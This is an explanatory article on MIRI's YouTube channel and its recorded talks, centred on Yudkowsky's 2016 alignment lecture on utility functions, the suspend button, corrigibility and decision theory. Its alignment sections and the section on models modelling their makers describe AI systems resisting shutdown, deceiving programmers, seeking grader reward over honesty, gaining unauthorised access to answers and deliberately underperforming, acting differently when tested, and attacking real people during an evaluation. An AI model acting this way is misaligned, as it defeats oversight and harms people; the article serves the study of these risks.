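# The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's YouTube channel

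## What is the channel, and what does it host?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Its YouTube channel hosts recorded talks on AI alignment and the theory of rational agents. The best-known video is "AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start", a lecture that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, gave at Stanford University in 2016. The largest documented set of videos comes from a three-week colloquium held the same year, where most of the speakers did not work for MIRI.

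Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists among its first projects Flare, a programming language meant to help build a superhuman AI. Within a few years the institute had turned most of its research to making such a system safe. From 2006 to 2012 it also ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, which covered subjects from AI to robotics and regenerative medicine. It sold the conference to Singularity University after the 2012 meeting and took its present name in 2013.

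MIRI says that from 2013 to 2018 its research concentrated on foundational mathematical problems relevant to alignment, and that it held a series of workshops for researchers. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. In MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris posted on the institute's site, Yudkowsky described it as the theory of making sufficiently advanced AIs that do a particular thing and "don't destroy the world as a side-effect". He credited the word "alignment" to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and disliked the rival names "AI control", "AI safety" and "AI risk".

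Within alignment, MIRI specialised in agent foundations, which is mathematical research on what it means for a system to reason, decide and keep its goals, without reference to any particular AI design. One such question is whether two programs that can read each other's source code can cooperate without either becoming exploitable. Philanthropists paid for much of this work. The foundation Open Philanthropy had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the EA Forum entry.

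That same month MIRI stopped publishing its newsletter. When the newsletter resumed in 2024, MIRI told readers that its new top priority was broad public communication, although it would still support some technical research. It had already set out this change in its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. Nearly all the talks MIRI has announced on its blog predate the change, so the recordings mostly show MIRI addressing researchers and students.

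### Which recordings are on MIRI's own channel

MIRI posts its announcements of recordings in the Video category of its blog. The table below is based on that category, not the channel's own list of uploads, and adds two talks by MIRI researchers that have no post there. "Unclear" marks a recording that MIRI shared without saying which channel published it.

| Talk | Occasion | Host of the recording |
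|---|---|---|
| Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, two talks | AGI-11 conference, 2011 | Unclear |
| Nick Bostrom on *Superintelligence* | UC Berkeley, September 2014 | BookTV, from C-SPAN |
| Nate Soares, "Why ain't you rich?" | Purdue University, September 2014 | Unclear |
| Sixteen colloquium lectures | MIRI's office, May and June 2016 | MIRI's channel |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky on AI alignment | Stanford University, May 2016 | MIRI's channel |
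| Jessica Taylor on machine learning and AI risk | EA Global, August 2016 | Unclear, perhaps the organisers |
| Andrew Critch on logical induction | EA Global, August 2016 | YouTube, posted by EA Global |
| Nate Soares on smarter-than-human AI | Google, announced April 2017 | Unclear |
| Scott Garrabrant on finite factored sets | Topos, 2021 | Unclear |

The category is an incomplete guide to the channel. MIRI added twelve posts to it between January 2014 and December 2023, four of them about the 2016 colloquium. One post has no recording and instead invites readers to a written question-and-answer session on the EA Forum. The category also includes at least one video that MIRI did not upload, from the Bostrom event.

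### Talks before 2016

The oldest recordings date from AGI-11, a 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. MIRI (2014) released two talks from it in January 2014, with slides and transcripts. Both present joint work by Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, who were on the staff in 2011. One is about whole brain emulation, which means running a human brain's workings on a computer, as a route to safe AGI. The other, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, is about whether a dislike of risk would make an AGI safer. In its transcript, Salamon tells the audience that the work was mostly Shulman's.

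Two more recordings followed in the autumn of 2014. Soares, then a MIRI research fellow, spoke at Purdue University's Dawn or Doom seminar on 18 September. According to Purdue's record, *Why Ain't You Rich?* (Soares, 2014) was about whether there is a formal theory of rationality that people would want a superintelligence to use, given that philosophers' existing theories have undesirable consequences in a machine. MIRI shared the video, slides and a transcript in October in *Nate Soares’ talk* (2014).

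Six days before the Purdue talk, Nick Bostrom lectured at UC Berkeley. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and had just published *Superintelligence*, a book on the prospects and dangers of AI that surpasses human minds. MIRI arranged the event, which it advertised in *Nick Bostrom to speak about Superintelligence at UC Berkeley* (2014), but did not host the recording. MIRI (2014) sent its readers to BookTV, the books service of the American broadcaster C-SPAN, which had the video and a transcript and was selling a DVD.

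### The 2016 colloquium

MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute co-hosted the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI) from 27 May to 17 June 2016 at MIRI's new office in downtown Berkeley. According to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, the series aimed to get people with different approaches to AI's reliability talking to one another, with an emphasis on technical questions that looked tractable at the time. Attendance was free. Talks of 20 to 55 minutes took place later in each week, small groups worked together at weekends, and Mondays and Tuesdays were mostly open. The programme ended just before ICML, a large machine learning conference.

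Each week had a theme, and the first was transparency. People often cannot follow an AI system's internal states and reasoning, which makes its behaviour hard to predict and its errors hard to correct. Russell opened the series by calling for the whole field to reorient towards provably beneficial systems, and promised to address the arguments of those who saw no need for this. Francesca Rossi of IBM Research asked how to build moral values into machines. Computer scientists already have formal ways of representing preferences, which rank possible actions. Rossi proposed starting from these because an ethical theory also ranks actions.

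Robustness, the second week's theme, concerned systems that fail gracefully and detectably. The standard guarantees of machine learning theory hold only where the data a system encounters in use resemble its training data. The organisers also worried about a problem more specific to alignment, that a system capable of planning might have an incentive to hide a failure that would get it shut down. The week's five recorded talks vary widely in how closely they address that problem. Stefano Ermon of Stanford presented methods of statistical inference with provable accuracy, a general machine learning topic. Jim Babcock spoke about how to contain an AGI during testing, when it might tamper with the test environment to reach the internet or falsify the results. Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, spoke about training an aligned agent by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

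Preference specification came third, and the organisers summed up the difficulty as wanting code to "do what I mean, not what I said". They expected the difficulty to grow as systems found more unexpected ways to reach a goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of UC Berkeley proposed a design for a useful agent that would let people switch it off. Tom Everitt of the Australian National University discussed agents that seize control of their own reward signal. Jan Leike of the Future of Humanity Institute covered the general theory of reinforcement learning in unknown environments. Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA described a plan to teach an agent values gradually.

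The last week covered agent models and multi-agent dilemmas, starting from the fact that an agent's actions change its surroundings. For instance, a widely used spam filter changes the mail it has to sort, because spammers adapt to it. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan discussed financial markets, where algorithms already did much of the trading. Stefano Albrecht of the University of Texas at Austin argued that an agent that models other agents should test whether its models are right. Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute discussed AIs designed to have little effect on the world, and Critch closed with a new theorem on cooperation between programs.

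Seventeen of the talks have public video or slides. MIRI lists only two of the seventeen speakers, Taylor and Critch, as its own staff. Two more came from the co-host and thirteen from neither organisation, including three from UC Berkeley. Only Taylor's and Critch's lectures present MIRI's own research, and Taylor's covers a new project to align systems resembling present-day machine learning. The colloquium lectures are therefore better evidence of whom MIRI wanted to talk to in 2016 than of MIRI's views. Several speakers could have given the same lecture even if they thought MIRI was quite wrong about the danger of AI.

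Sixteen of the seventeen talks have video. The exception is a talk on transparency by Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, which has only slides. It was part of the first weekend workshop, and MIRI links to no recordings from any of the four workshops. Recordings would have been awkward to watch, because participants set the agenda on the spot and split into changing groups. One further scheduled lecture, by Jaan Altosaar of Princeton and Columbia, has neither video nor slides.

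MIRI uploaded the colloquium recordings itself, in four batches that followed the weekly themes. It announced the second batch on 15 August, about two months after the colloquium ended (MIRI, 2016), and filed the third, on preference specification, in the same category as the second.

### The Stanford talk and after

Yudkowsky spoke at Stanford in May 2016, a few weeks before the colloquium began, as part of the Symbolic Systems programme's distinguished speaker series. The video came out several months later. In *AI Alignment*, the MIRI post announcing the YouTube video, Yudkowsky describes the lecture as an introduction to some open technical problems, the larger picture around them and what it is like to work in such a new field. The post came with slides, notes and a nearly complete transcript, and pointed to a shorter version that Yudkowsky gave at New York University in October.

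The next post in the category, dated 28 February 2017, features a talk from EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference. The post (MIRI, 2017) is written in the first person, and the speaker was Taylor, who surveyed the project from the colloquium lecture for a general audience. This is also the recording most likely to be described as a workshop. The slides, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), have the heading "Outline of the workshop", but they lay out a 45-minute talk followed by 15 minutes of questions. A republished version, Taylor's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, describes the recording as "up online" but doesn't give its location.

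Critch's lecture at the same conference was about logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. EA Global (2016) posted it with a link into a YouTube playlist. If the organisers handled all their speakers' videos the same way, Taylor's video is probably theirs too.

Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, gave the Google talk, which was inspired by Yudkowsky's Stanford lecture. MIRI posted *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* (2017) on 12 April, and six days later the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit concerned with AI risk, republished the video with the modified transcript by Soares (2017). Google has its own YouTube channel for visiting speakers, so the talk's prominence on MIRI's blog is weak evidence that MIRI uploaded it.

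The Video category has no posts for more than six years after April 2017. MIRI's researchers kept giving recorded talks in that time, including two by Garrabrant in 2021 that have no post in the category. The first, at Topos, presented finite factored sets, a new mathematical treatment of cause and time. MIRI's *June 2021 Newsletter* (2021) recommended the video as the best introduction for most people to what it called one of the institute's largest results. Garrabrant gave a second version twelve days later to an online meetup of LessWrong, the community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays. The organisers' post, *This Sunday 12pm PT Scott Garrabrant on Finite Factored Sets*, links to a recording and transcript of each talk.

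The only later entry is a statement from 6 December 2023, when a MIRI representative took part in a US Senate forum on AI risk. MIRI's more recent news has been about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, and the documentary *The AI Doc*, which MIRI announced on its blog but outside the Video category. The category also omits Garrabrant's lectures, so its lack of entries on the book doesn't show that the channel has been idle since 2023.

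## What does Yudkowsky's Stanford talk argue, and how has it held up?

Yudkowsky gave the talk on 5 May 2016, and MIRI announced the video on 28 December. In the abstract, which appears in *The AI Alignment Problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016), he asked whether someone who could formally specify a powerful agent's preferences could get it to move one strawberry onto a plate safely. He answered that nobody yet knew how. He began the talk with the claim that advanced AI systems will behave as if they have a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. He then showed how simple utility functions go wrong and explained why he expected the faults to be hard to fix by trial and error.

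### Coherence and its critics

Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. Because there is always some tiny chance of harm, a robot that took this literally would never act on the other laws. Yudkowsky's more basic objection was that the laws are not a utility function. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose will spend a lot of money on taxis only to end up back where they started. To avoid this, they have to rank the three cities.

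His main example is the Allais paradox. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function is consistent with both choices. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice means that the utility of $1 million is more than 0.9 times that of $5 million. The second means that half the utility of $1 million is less than 0.45 times that of $5 million, so the utility of $1 million is less than 0.9 times that of $5 million.

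Yudkowsky then showed how someone could exploit this inconsistency to take a person's money. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss. On heads the person plays, and on tails they get nothing. A switch sets which gamble they will play on heads, and it starts on the certain million. Before the toss, the person prefers the 45% chance of $5 million, so they pay a penny to move the switch. If the coin lands heads, they now prefer the certain million and pay another penny to move the switch back, which leaves them with the original gamble and two pennies poorer. Yudkowsky concluded that agents advanced enough to avoid such mistakes will act as if they have consistent probabilities and a utility function.

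The trick only catches people who don't plan ahead. Someone who foresaw the second payment would keep the first penny.

Rohin Shah objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that the conclusion rules nothing out. Any agent maximises utility perfectly if its utility is defined as 1 whenever it does what it was going to do anyway and 0 otherwise. A robot that constantly twitches meets this standard, and nobody can exploit it, but it has no goal in the ordinary sense and no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown. Shah agreed that no one would build such a robot, but that is a fact about builders and doesn't follow from the mathematics of rational choice.

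Elliott Thornley made a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard theorem, that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. One of them, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. If the agent is exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to one option makes it prefer that option. But someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may well stay torn when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

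A trader could try to exploit the gap by offering the album for the egg and dollar, and then the egg alone for the album, which would leave the owner a dollar poorer. The owner can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley showed that this rule never requires the owner to act against their own preferences, provided that those preferences aren't circular and the owner can foresee the trades. So an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility.

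Shah says that every agent maximises some utility function and Thornley says that some don't, but the two are talking about different things. Shah means a function that scores an agent's entire history, including its actions. Thornley means preferences between the outcomes on offer.

Defenders of the argument have mostly tried to fill its gaps. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) accepts Shah's reasoning as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that incoherent agents face pressure to become coherent. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness.

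Training is probably the best candidate for the missing step. Developers who reward a system for getting results will tend to weed out twitching and circular trades, whether or not the theorems rule them out. Yudkowsky's picture may therefore fit many of the systems people build, but the reason would depend on how people build them.

### Filling a cauldron

The next example comes from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fetch water and the broom floods the workshop. Yudkowsky imagined a robot whose utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The robot always takes the action with the highest expected utility. He admitted that a cartoon is not evidence, but thought this robot could plausibly behave like the broom.

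One reason is that people care about much more than the cauldron. MIRI's slides give the human utility function extra terms: −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if it's funny and −1,000 if someone dies. (The abridged transcript drops the minus signs.) The robot's function lacks these terms. That would do no harm if the robot could only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, but it matters once the robot can flood the workshop, because its function doesn't penalize flooding.

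The other reason is that the job never ends, because the robot can't be completely certain that the cauldron is full. A 99.99% chance of a full cauldron scores 0.9999, while a 99.9% chance scores 0.999, and the function subtracts nothing for water or effort. Any action that makes a full cauldron even slightly more likely therefore raises the robot's expected score.

An obvious fix is to subtract a penalty for side effects, so that a full cauldron scores 1 minus the robot's impact on the world. This requires a definition of impact. Yudkowsky first tried counting everything in the robot's world model that an action affects, which works only while the model is crude. Once the robot learns that every particle it moves exerts a gravitational pull on every other particle, all actions will incur the same penalty.

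His second attempt compares the world after an action with the world in which the robot does nothing, and adds up the differences. A robot that cured someone's cancer would then have a reason to make sure the patient still died, to keep the death statistics unchanged. Chaotic systems such as the weather cause a different problem. If any action eventually moves the air molecules, the robot may as well rearrange the atmosphere however it likes. It might also trick people into thinking it had done nothing.

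### The suspend button

If low impact is hard to define, people might settle for a way to switch the robot off, which Yudkowsky called a suspend button. The problem is to design an agent that neither prevents people from pressing the button nor provokes them into pressing it. Yudkowsky (2016) says in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* that Stuart Armstrong was the first to study this problem. Soares and colleagues also discuss it in *Corrigibility*. An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction from its operators.

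The cauldron robot is not corrigible. It has a reason to build copies of itself in case someone stops it, even without a survival instinct, because the copies make a full cauldron more likely.

Suppose the designers give the robot a utility of 1 for a full cauldron while the button is off, and 1 for suspending itself safely while the button is on. Suspending itself is easy, so the robot might expect a utility of 0.99 from that and 0.95 from filling the cauldron. It would then press the button or goad someone into pressing it. (The slide describes this case but prints the inequality backwards.) If the robot expected more utility from filling the cauldron, it would keep people away from the button.

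The next proposal, utility indifference, adds a correction to make the two sides equal. If N is the normal utility from the cauldron and S is the utility from suspending, the robot's utility is:

N, if the button is off

S + θ, if the button is on

where θ = (highest expected N) − (highest expected S)

With the numbers above, θ is 0.95 − 0.99 = −0.04. If someone presses the button, the robot can expect 0.99 − 0.04 = 0.95, the same as if no one does, so it gains nothing by causing or preventing a press.

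The robot's own actions change the two maximums. Yudkowsky explained that the approach fails because θ changes with them and cancels out any damage to the button. The table adds two invented actions to the example, both of which make suspension impossible.

| What the robot does first | Best N | Best S | θ | Value if someone presses | Value if no one presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 0.95 | 0.99 | −0.04 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
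| Disconnects the button | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Builds helpers that ignore the button | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The last two columns always match, so the chance of a press doesn't affect the robot's choice. It ranks its actions by N alone, as it would if it were certain no one would ever press the button. Disconnecting the button lowers S by 0.99, but θ rises by 0.99 to compensate. The robot therefore has no reason to keep the button working, and it has a reason to build the helpers.

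A third proposal, which came from Taylor, looks for a policy that is the best choice given the chance of a press that the policy itself creates. The formula in MIRI's transcript appears to have ON and OFF the wrong way round, as do the slides, because it pairs the cauldron with a pressed button. Corrected, it requires a policy π₀ that is among the policies π with the highest value of:

E[N | π, OFF] × P(OFF | π₀) + E[S | π, ON] × P(ON | π₀)

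Often there is no such policy. For example, a robot that works at full speed might alarm people into pressing the button, while one that stays ready to suspend itself would not. Staying ready is the better policy if a press is likely, but it makes a press unlikely, and then working at full speed is better. Yudkowsky mentioned an amended version that always has a solution, but said the solutions are odd.

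He left the problem open. Since then, Hadfield-Menell has proposed making the agent unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to let them switch it off. Thornley has proposed using preferential gaps. An agent with no preference between shutting down early and late wouldn't give anything up to change the timing. This approach doesn't need θ, but developers would have to train such preferences into a system and make sure they last.

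### Goals that survive self-modification

Yudkowsky expected that most agents able to rewrite their own code would avoid changing their goals, for the same reason that Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to murder people. The difficulty is writing a program that provably behaves this way. A noughts-and-crosses program could check its successor by simulating every possible game, but then the successor could never be cleverer than the program checking it. A self-improving agent would need to trust its successor the way people trust a chess program to win even when they can't predict its moves.

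Yudkowsky reported some progress on this, and asked how one would solve it with unlimited computing power. If people can't solve a problem even then, he argued, they don't yet understand what they are asking for. He took the idea from the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited power could play it perfectly, and 47 years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion.

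### Why Yudkowsky expected difficulty

All this would matter less if highly capable AI systems naturally had good goals, but Yudkowsky denied that they would. He cited orthogonality, the claim that a highly capable agent could have almost any goal, such as making paperclips. He combined this with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would adopt similar means. For example, an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants diamonds would both benefit from gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Shah's objection applies here, because instrumental convergence needs an agent that cares about outcomes, and the twitching robot doesn't, so it has no use for resources.

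To explain why well-meaning programmers would still fail, Yudkowsky told a fable about an AGI whose goal is to produce smiles. At first it can do so only by making people happy. After an upgrade it thinks of giving them heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. After another upgrade it considers altering people's brains to produce natural opiates, which the penalty doesn't cover. By now it also understands that the programmers would change its goal if they knew, so it keeps its behaviour reassuring. Eventually it becomes powerful enough to do as it likes, and may fill the galaxies with molecular smiley faces.

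Yudkowsky calls the move from heroin to natural opiates a nearest unblocked strategy. When programmers forbid the best option, the next best is often something very similar that just escapes the ban. Listing the bad options in advance doesn't work either, because people tend not to think of the strange ones. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber once proposed that an AGI should aim to compress data about its environment, because this would lead it to value science and art. Yudkowsky pointed out that it could meet that goal better by encrypting long streams of data and then revealing the key to itself.

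The fable also suggests that testing may not help. Yudkowsky compared testing an AI system to drawing balls from a barrel. Once the system has become smarter, it is like a second barrel, and you learn nothing about that one however many balls you draw from the first.

Yudkowsky summed up the difficulty with three comparisons. Rocket parts face stresses that ordinary machines never do, and greater-than-human intelligence may put similar stresses on an algorithm. A space probe may be out of reach when something goes wrong, so there may be only one attempt. Cryptographers plan for an intelligent opponent, and an AI system that has gone wrong might search for ways around its safeguards.

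These arguments depend on how capable AI becomes, so someone who expects it to stay below human level has little reason to worry about the outcome in the fable. Yudkowsky noted that most people found rapid gains in capability the most controversial part, but said that most of the disasters don't necessarily rely on them. That is fair for the smile-maximiser's deception, which requires the AI to understand its programmers and could develop slowly.

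### Can AI systems now model their makers?

Yudkowsky discusses an AI that realises its programmers exist and may change its goals if they dislike its behaviour. In 2016 he said this understanding was "far beyond what present-day AIs can do". Current models can do much of this. They reason about whoever is judging them and behave differently depending on what they conclude.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They studied the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while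 OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early version's figures were 40% and 24%. Training had made the model much more likely to choose what it believed the grader rewarded over what its developers wanted. The same trend appeared on average across 14 coding tests of trivial choices, such as which quotation marks to use. However, these were unfinished versions of o3, and the results apply only to the kinds of task tested.

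The study confirms that a model can act on beliefs about how it is judged, but it doesn't show a model protecting its goals from its programmers, as the fable requires. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. They also recount a case of strategic deception from Anthropic that comes closer to the fable, though it involved only a single task. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the task's answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

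Models also suspect that they are being tested. When the UK's AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether they were monitored.

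It is less clear how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complained that the company said little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) described a small experiment on this question and called the work very tentative. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a task designed to tempt it in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%).

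If the result holds up, it supports a stronger version of Yudkowsky's warning about testing. His second barrel represented a smarter AI system, but here a single model behaved differently when it detected that it was being tested.

Believing in a test can also make behaviour worse, a possibility missing from the fable. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The smile-maximiser behaves well because it knows that people are watching, whereas Mythos 5 seems to have treated the idea of a test as permission to attack. This explanation may be too generous, because the model also frequently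 attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

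## What do the agent foundations and decision theory lectures teach?

In his Stanford talk, Yudkowsky assumed that an advanced agent would seek the highest expected utility. The standard theories of rational choice are all based on maximizing expected utility, but they calculate it differently and sometimes recommend opposite actions. Soares discussed the faults of these theories in "Why ain't you rich?", a talk at Purdue whose recording may not be on MIRI's channel. The other lectures explained here, by Critch, Hadfield-Menell and Everitt, come from the 2016 colloquium and are on the channel.

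### Newcomb's problem

Soares's title echoes a taunt from the debate over Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the person to take that box alone.

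Evidential decision theory rates an action by how well things are likely to turn out, given that the person takes it:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000

Taking one box has the higher expected value if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Causal decision theory counts only what an action causes. By the time the person chooses, the million is either in the opaque box or not, and their choice can't change that. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking only that box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. But people who reason this way nearly always find the opaque box empty, so one-boxers object that this reasoning leaves them poorer.

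Soares concluded that the existing theories were not good enough for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares later proposed a replacement in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) explains that people who follow the new theory choose as if they were deciding for every copy of their decision algorithm. The predictor's model of the person counts as one of these copies. If the algorithm chooses to take one box, the model made the same choice earlier, so the million is there.

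The smoking lesion problem shows how this differs from evidential decision theory. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Evidential decision theory advises against smoking, because choosing to smoke is evidence of having the gene. Functional decision theory permits it, because the gene doesn't contain a copy of anyone's decision algorithm. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) offered new counterexamples to both older theories and argued that functional decision theory handles them all.

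Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the taunt compares people who had different opportunities. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow presents the argument as a dialogue in which Chloe, a two-boxer, objects that the one-boxer faced a full box and could have left with $1,001,000, while the two-boxer faced an empty one and got all the money there was. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes the same point with a version in which both boxes are transparent. Anyone can then see that taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, so Schwarz says that people who take one box are irrational, even though nearly all of them leave with a million dollars.

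Soares had asked a slightly different question, about which theory people would *want* a superintelligence to use. A designer who chooses a program before the predictor examines it does affect the prediction, so even a causal decision theorist would build a machine that takes one box. Two-boxers can be right about rational choice and still not want their machines to take both boxes. This argument doesn't cover predictions made before the machine was designed, where the two theories still disagree.

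### Programs that read each other's code

Few people will ever meet a predictor like Newcomb's, but a computer program can easily meet another program that has read its code. Critch's lecture was about two such programs playing the prisoner's dilemma once, with no reputation to protect. The first number in each cell is the first program's payoff:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
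| **First cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting raises a program's own payoff by 1, whatever the other program does, and lowers the other's by 2. If both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 2 it would get if both cooperated.

Programs that can read each other's code can reach a better outcome. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz discussed a program, since nicknamed CliqueBot, that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. The best program to submit against CliqueBot is CliqueBot itself, because any other program gets at most 1. But adding a single comment makes the codes differ, as does writing one program in C++ and the other in Python. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compared a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A program could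 instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if the opponent does the same, neither ever finishes.

Their alternative, FairBot, looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When FairBot plays another FairBot, both cooperate. This result is harder to see, because each program seems to be waiting for the other to go first, so one might expect both searches to fail. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) reported asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and that all of them gave either the wrong answer or a bad argument for the right one.

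The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. It applies to systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if p is provable, then p is true", it can prove p. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first.

1. The first program cooperates if it finds a proof of B, so if B is provable, A is true.
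2. The second cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so if A is provable, B is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, and by the first two steps both are true.
4. The system can prove step 3 from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem it can therefore prove "A and B", so both searches succeed.

The two programs can have different code, be written in different languages, and even use different proof systems, within limits.

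By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if p is provable, then p" can also prove p. The proof uses a sentence S that means "if S is provable, then p". Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove that S is provable, and combining this with S gives a proof of p. Since p is provable, the assumption implies that p is true. The system has now proved that if S is provable, then p, which is S itself. S is therefore provable, and p follows.

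The same logic can lead to mutual defection. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a program called CUPOD, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection". Two CUPODs defect against each other, even though CUPOD sounds friendlier than FairBot because it gives opponents the benefit of the doubt. The proof uses the same four steps as above, with A and B standing for defecting instead of cooperating.

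Barasz and colleagues proved most of their results for programs that can search through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. They expected the results to carry over to limited searches. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for searches that stop at a set number of characters, and showed that two FairBots cooperate once the limit is high enough. The result extends to different programs with different limits, as long as each cooperates when it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and searches longer when its opponent's code is longer.

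The limit on proof length can change whether CUPOD cooperates. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a CUPOD limited to proofs of 10 characters cooperates with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, it finds a proof and defects.

Another weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to exploit such programs. It cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but not with unconditional cooperators.

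Critch used the result to argue against causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same time. Neither printout can affect the other, so a causal decision theorist would say that one of the programs could do better by printing "defect" and collecting 3. But no program can get 3 from FairBot. If a program were going to defect, FairBot wouldn't have found a proof that it would cooperate. As in Newcomb's problem, the opponent has in effect responded to the program's choice before the program makes it.

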